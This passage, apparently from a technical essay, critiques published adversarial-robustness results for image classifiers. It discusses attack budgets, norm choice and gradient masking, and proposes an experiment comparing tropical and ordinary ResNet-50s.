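A medical example shows both floor and ceiling effects. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that rates how clearly an object shows up in a CT scan. Before adversarial training, FGSM changed the rating in up to about 75% of cases. Afterwards, its success rate was almost zero for perturbation budgets up to 0.01, peaked at about 60% near 0.1, and matched its success rate against the original network above 0.2. At 0.01, a new architecture could hardly have lowered the success rate any further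 after adversarial training.

The peak is a sign that the attack is imperfect. A perfect attack can't become less successful as the budget grows, because a larger budget also allows all the smaller perturbations. FGSM always takes a step of size ε, so it can overshoot. Balli and colleagues also report that the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52% to 7%. Here too, the perturbation sizes would give more information about the boundary.

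Two other curves, both from *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, look suspicious for different reasons. Success rates barely change as the budget grows from 2/255 to 32/255. For vision transformers attacked with full access, they stay between 99.5% and 100%, a ceiling that arises because even the smallest budget was too large to distinguish the networks. For convolutional networks they stay between 93.1% and 94.1%, and a ceiling doesn't explain why about 6% of attacks still fail at the largest budget. Some of the attacks probably failed to use the larger budgets fully.

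*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. On CIFAR-10, both versions of a six-layer network keep about 75% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks of size 0.25. At sizes of 2.0 and above, the reinforcement-learning version leads by more than 50 points and never falls below 55.77%. These figures probably don't reflect the networks' true distances to the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues estimate that perturbations of 0.25 fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every image, and that perturbations of 2 do the same to an adversarially trained one. Although the networks differ, a more likely explanation is that the attack was weak against both versions, especially the reinforcement-learning one. The paper itself attributes the gap to less informative gradients, so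 gradient masking can distort results even when accuracy is measured across a full range of perturbation sizes.

### The choice of norm

The choice of norm, like the choice of budget, can reverse a robustness ranking. Suppose two linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give an image the same score. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the image is equally far from the two decision boundaries in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is inversely proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the first classifier and 1.4 for the second, so the second classifier's ℓ∞ distance is 29% shorter. An architectural change that spreads a network's weights over more pixels could therefore look neutral in ℓ2 and harmful in ℓ∞.

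*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) compares two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 PGD at 0.5, the network trained on ℓ2 perturbations kept 75% accuracy and the one trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 66.3%. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 0.025, the order reversed, with 54% for the ℓ2-trained network and 68.3% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The two attack budgets don't match, which weakens Garaev and colleagues' conclusion that ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous in general. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.025 produces an ℓ2 length of 1.39, nearly three times the ℓ2 budget.

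An attack can also become less reliable when the test norm differs from the training norm. Shirian and colleagues ran two ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet networks, SLIDE and a version of AutoPGD, with the same budget. On an ordinary ResNet-50, SLIDE succeeded 86.3% of the time and AutoPGD 89.0%. On an XCiT transformer trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, the rates were 6.0% and 20.8%. Pasque and colleagues also used SLIDE after ℓ∞ adversarial training. If SLIDE missed many adversarial examples there too, its nearly equal success rates against their three CIFAR-10 networks are weak evidence that the networks are equally robust in ℓ1. But on two CIFAR-10 networks whose training had included ℓ1 perturbations, the two attacks' success rates differed by less than a percentage point.

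The main experiment by Shirian and colleagues suggests why ℓ∞ training might cause this. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single colour value. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a cap of 16/255 lowered AutoPGD's success rate only from 96.0% to 92.7%. On the ℓ∞-trained transformers, even the loosest cap, 64/255, eliminated more than a twentieth of AutoPGD's successes. Training against small changes to every pixel probably leaves large changes to a few pixels as the attacker's best option, and an attack that is bad at finding those will make the network look more robust than it is.

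### An experiment to separate the three views

None of the studies so far combines strong attacks, a range of budgets and measurements of curvature on all four networks. An experiment that did could distinguish between the three views. The tropical ResNet-50 is the best network to start with because it has the clearest loss of an architectural gain and exactly as many trainable weights as the ordinary version.

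Separate networks of each architecture would be trained with standard training and with multi-step adversarial training at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The increasing strengths would show whether the gain fades gradually as the boundary straightens. Each architecture would also be trained with CURE, the curvature penalty, and no adversarial training. With five random seeds for each combination, that makes 60 networks, 40 of them adversarially trained. Based on the time Pasque and colleagues needed for one adversarial training run, those 40 would take about 25 days on the same hardware.

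Several seeds are necessary because an interaction combines the random variation of four networks. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the interaction computed from single runs has a standard error of 0.6 points. Using five seeds per network reduces it to about 0.27 points, which would be enough to detect an interaction of one point but not to reliably detect one of 0.3 points.

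The networks' clean accuracy should match as closely as possible, and the comparison of distances should use only images that all the networks classify correctly. Otherwise a network could look more robust just because it misclassifies the difficult images before any attack.

The attacks need the most care. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with losses that push the boundary away from the data. At 8/255, one network kept 49.26% accuracy under AutoPGD and another kept 33.52%. Under the full AutoAttack, the first fell to 0.13% and the second only to 33.24%. The experiment should therefore include gradient-free attacks and an attack that replaces the maxima and minima of the tropical distance with smooth approximations. The result for each image should be the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds. *On Evaluating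 Adversarial Robustness* also recommends increasing the perturbation budget until attacks succeed on every image. The attack used in training should also be adapted to the tropical layer.

Finally, one would measure the slope of the loss and the curvature of the decision boundary in every network, using the method of Paiton and colleagues for the curvature. That method would require training both architectures with smooth activations, and the tropical layer with its smooth approximation. The CURE penalty should be strong enough to bring curvature down to the level of one of the adversarially trained networks, because a gain that survived a weaker penalty would prove little.

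The three views make different predictions about the gap between the tropical and ordinary networks' distances to the boundary.

| | Adversarial training overrides the architecture | Architecture still matters | The gain was never real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, strongest attacks | Clear gap | Gap of any size | Almost no gap |
| Stronger adversarial training | Gap shrinks towards zero | Gap remains or grows | Almost no gap at any strength |
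| CURE alone | Gap shrinks if straightening is the cause | Gap remains | Almost no gap; weak attacks improve |
| Boundary curvature | Differs at first, then converges | Can converge while the gap remains | Higher in the tropical network if curvature misled the attacks |

Only the strongest attacks on the networks with standard training can distinguish the views in the first and last columns.

The CURE networks test Pasque and colleagues' explanation. If the gap closes under adversarial training but stays open under CURE at the same curvature, adversarial training overrides this architecture, though not by straightening the boundary. Adversarial training and the architecture might both limit the slope, or the networks might have reached a shared ceiling on robustness. With a ceiling, the gap would depend on how robust the networks are, so it should be equally small in CURE and adversarially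 trained networks with the same robust accuracy, even if their curvatures differ.

If the gap also closes under CURE, straightening becomes the leading explanation. But CURE can reduce the slope too, so the slope measurements still matter. The result would be convincing only if the gap tracked curvature more closely than slope across training strengths.
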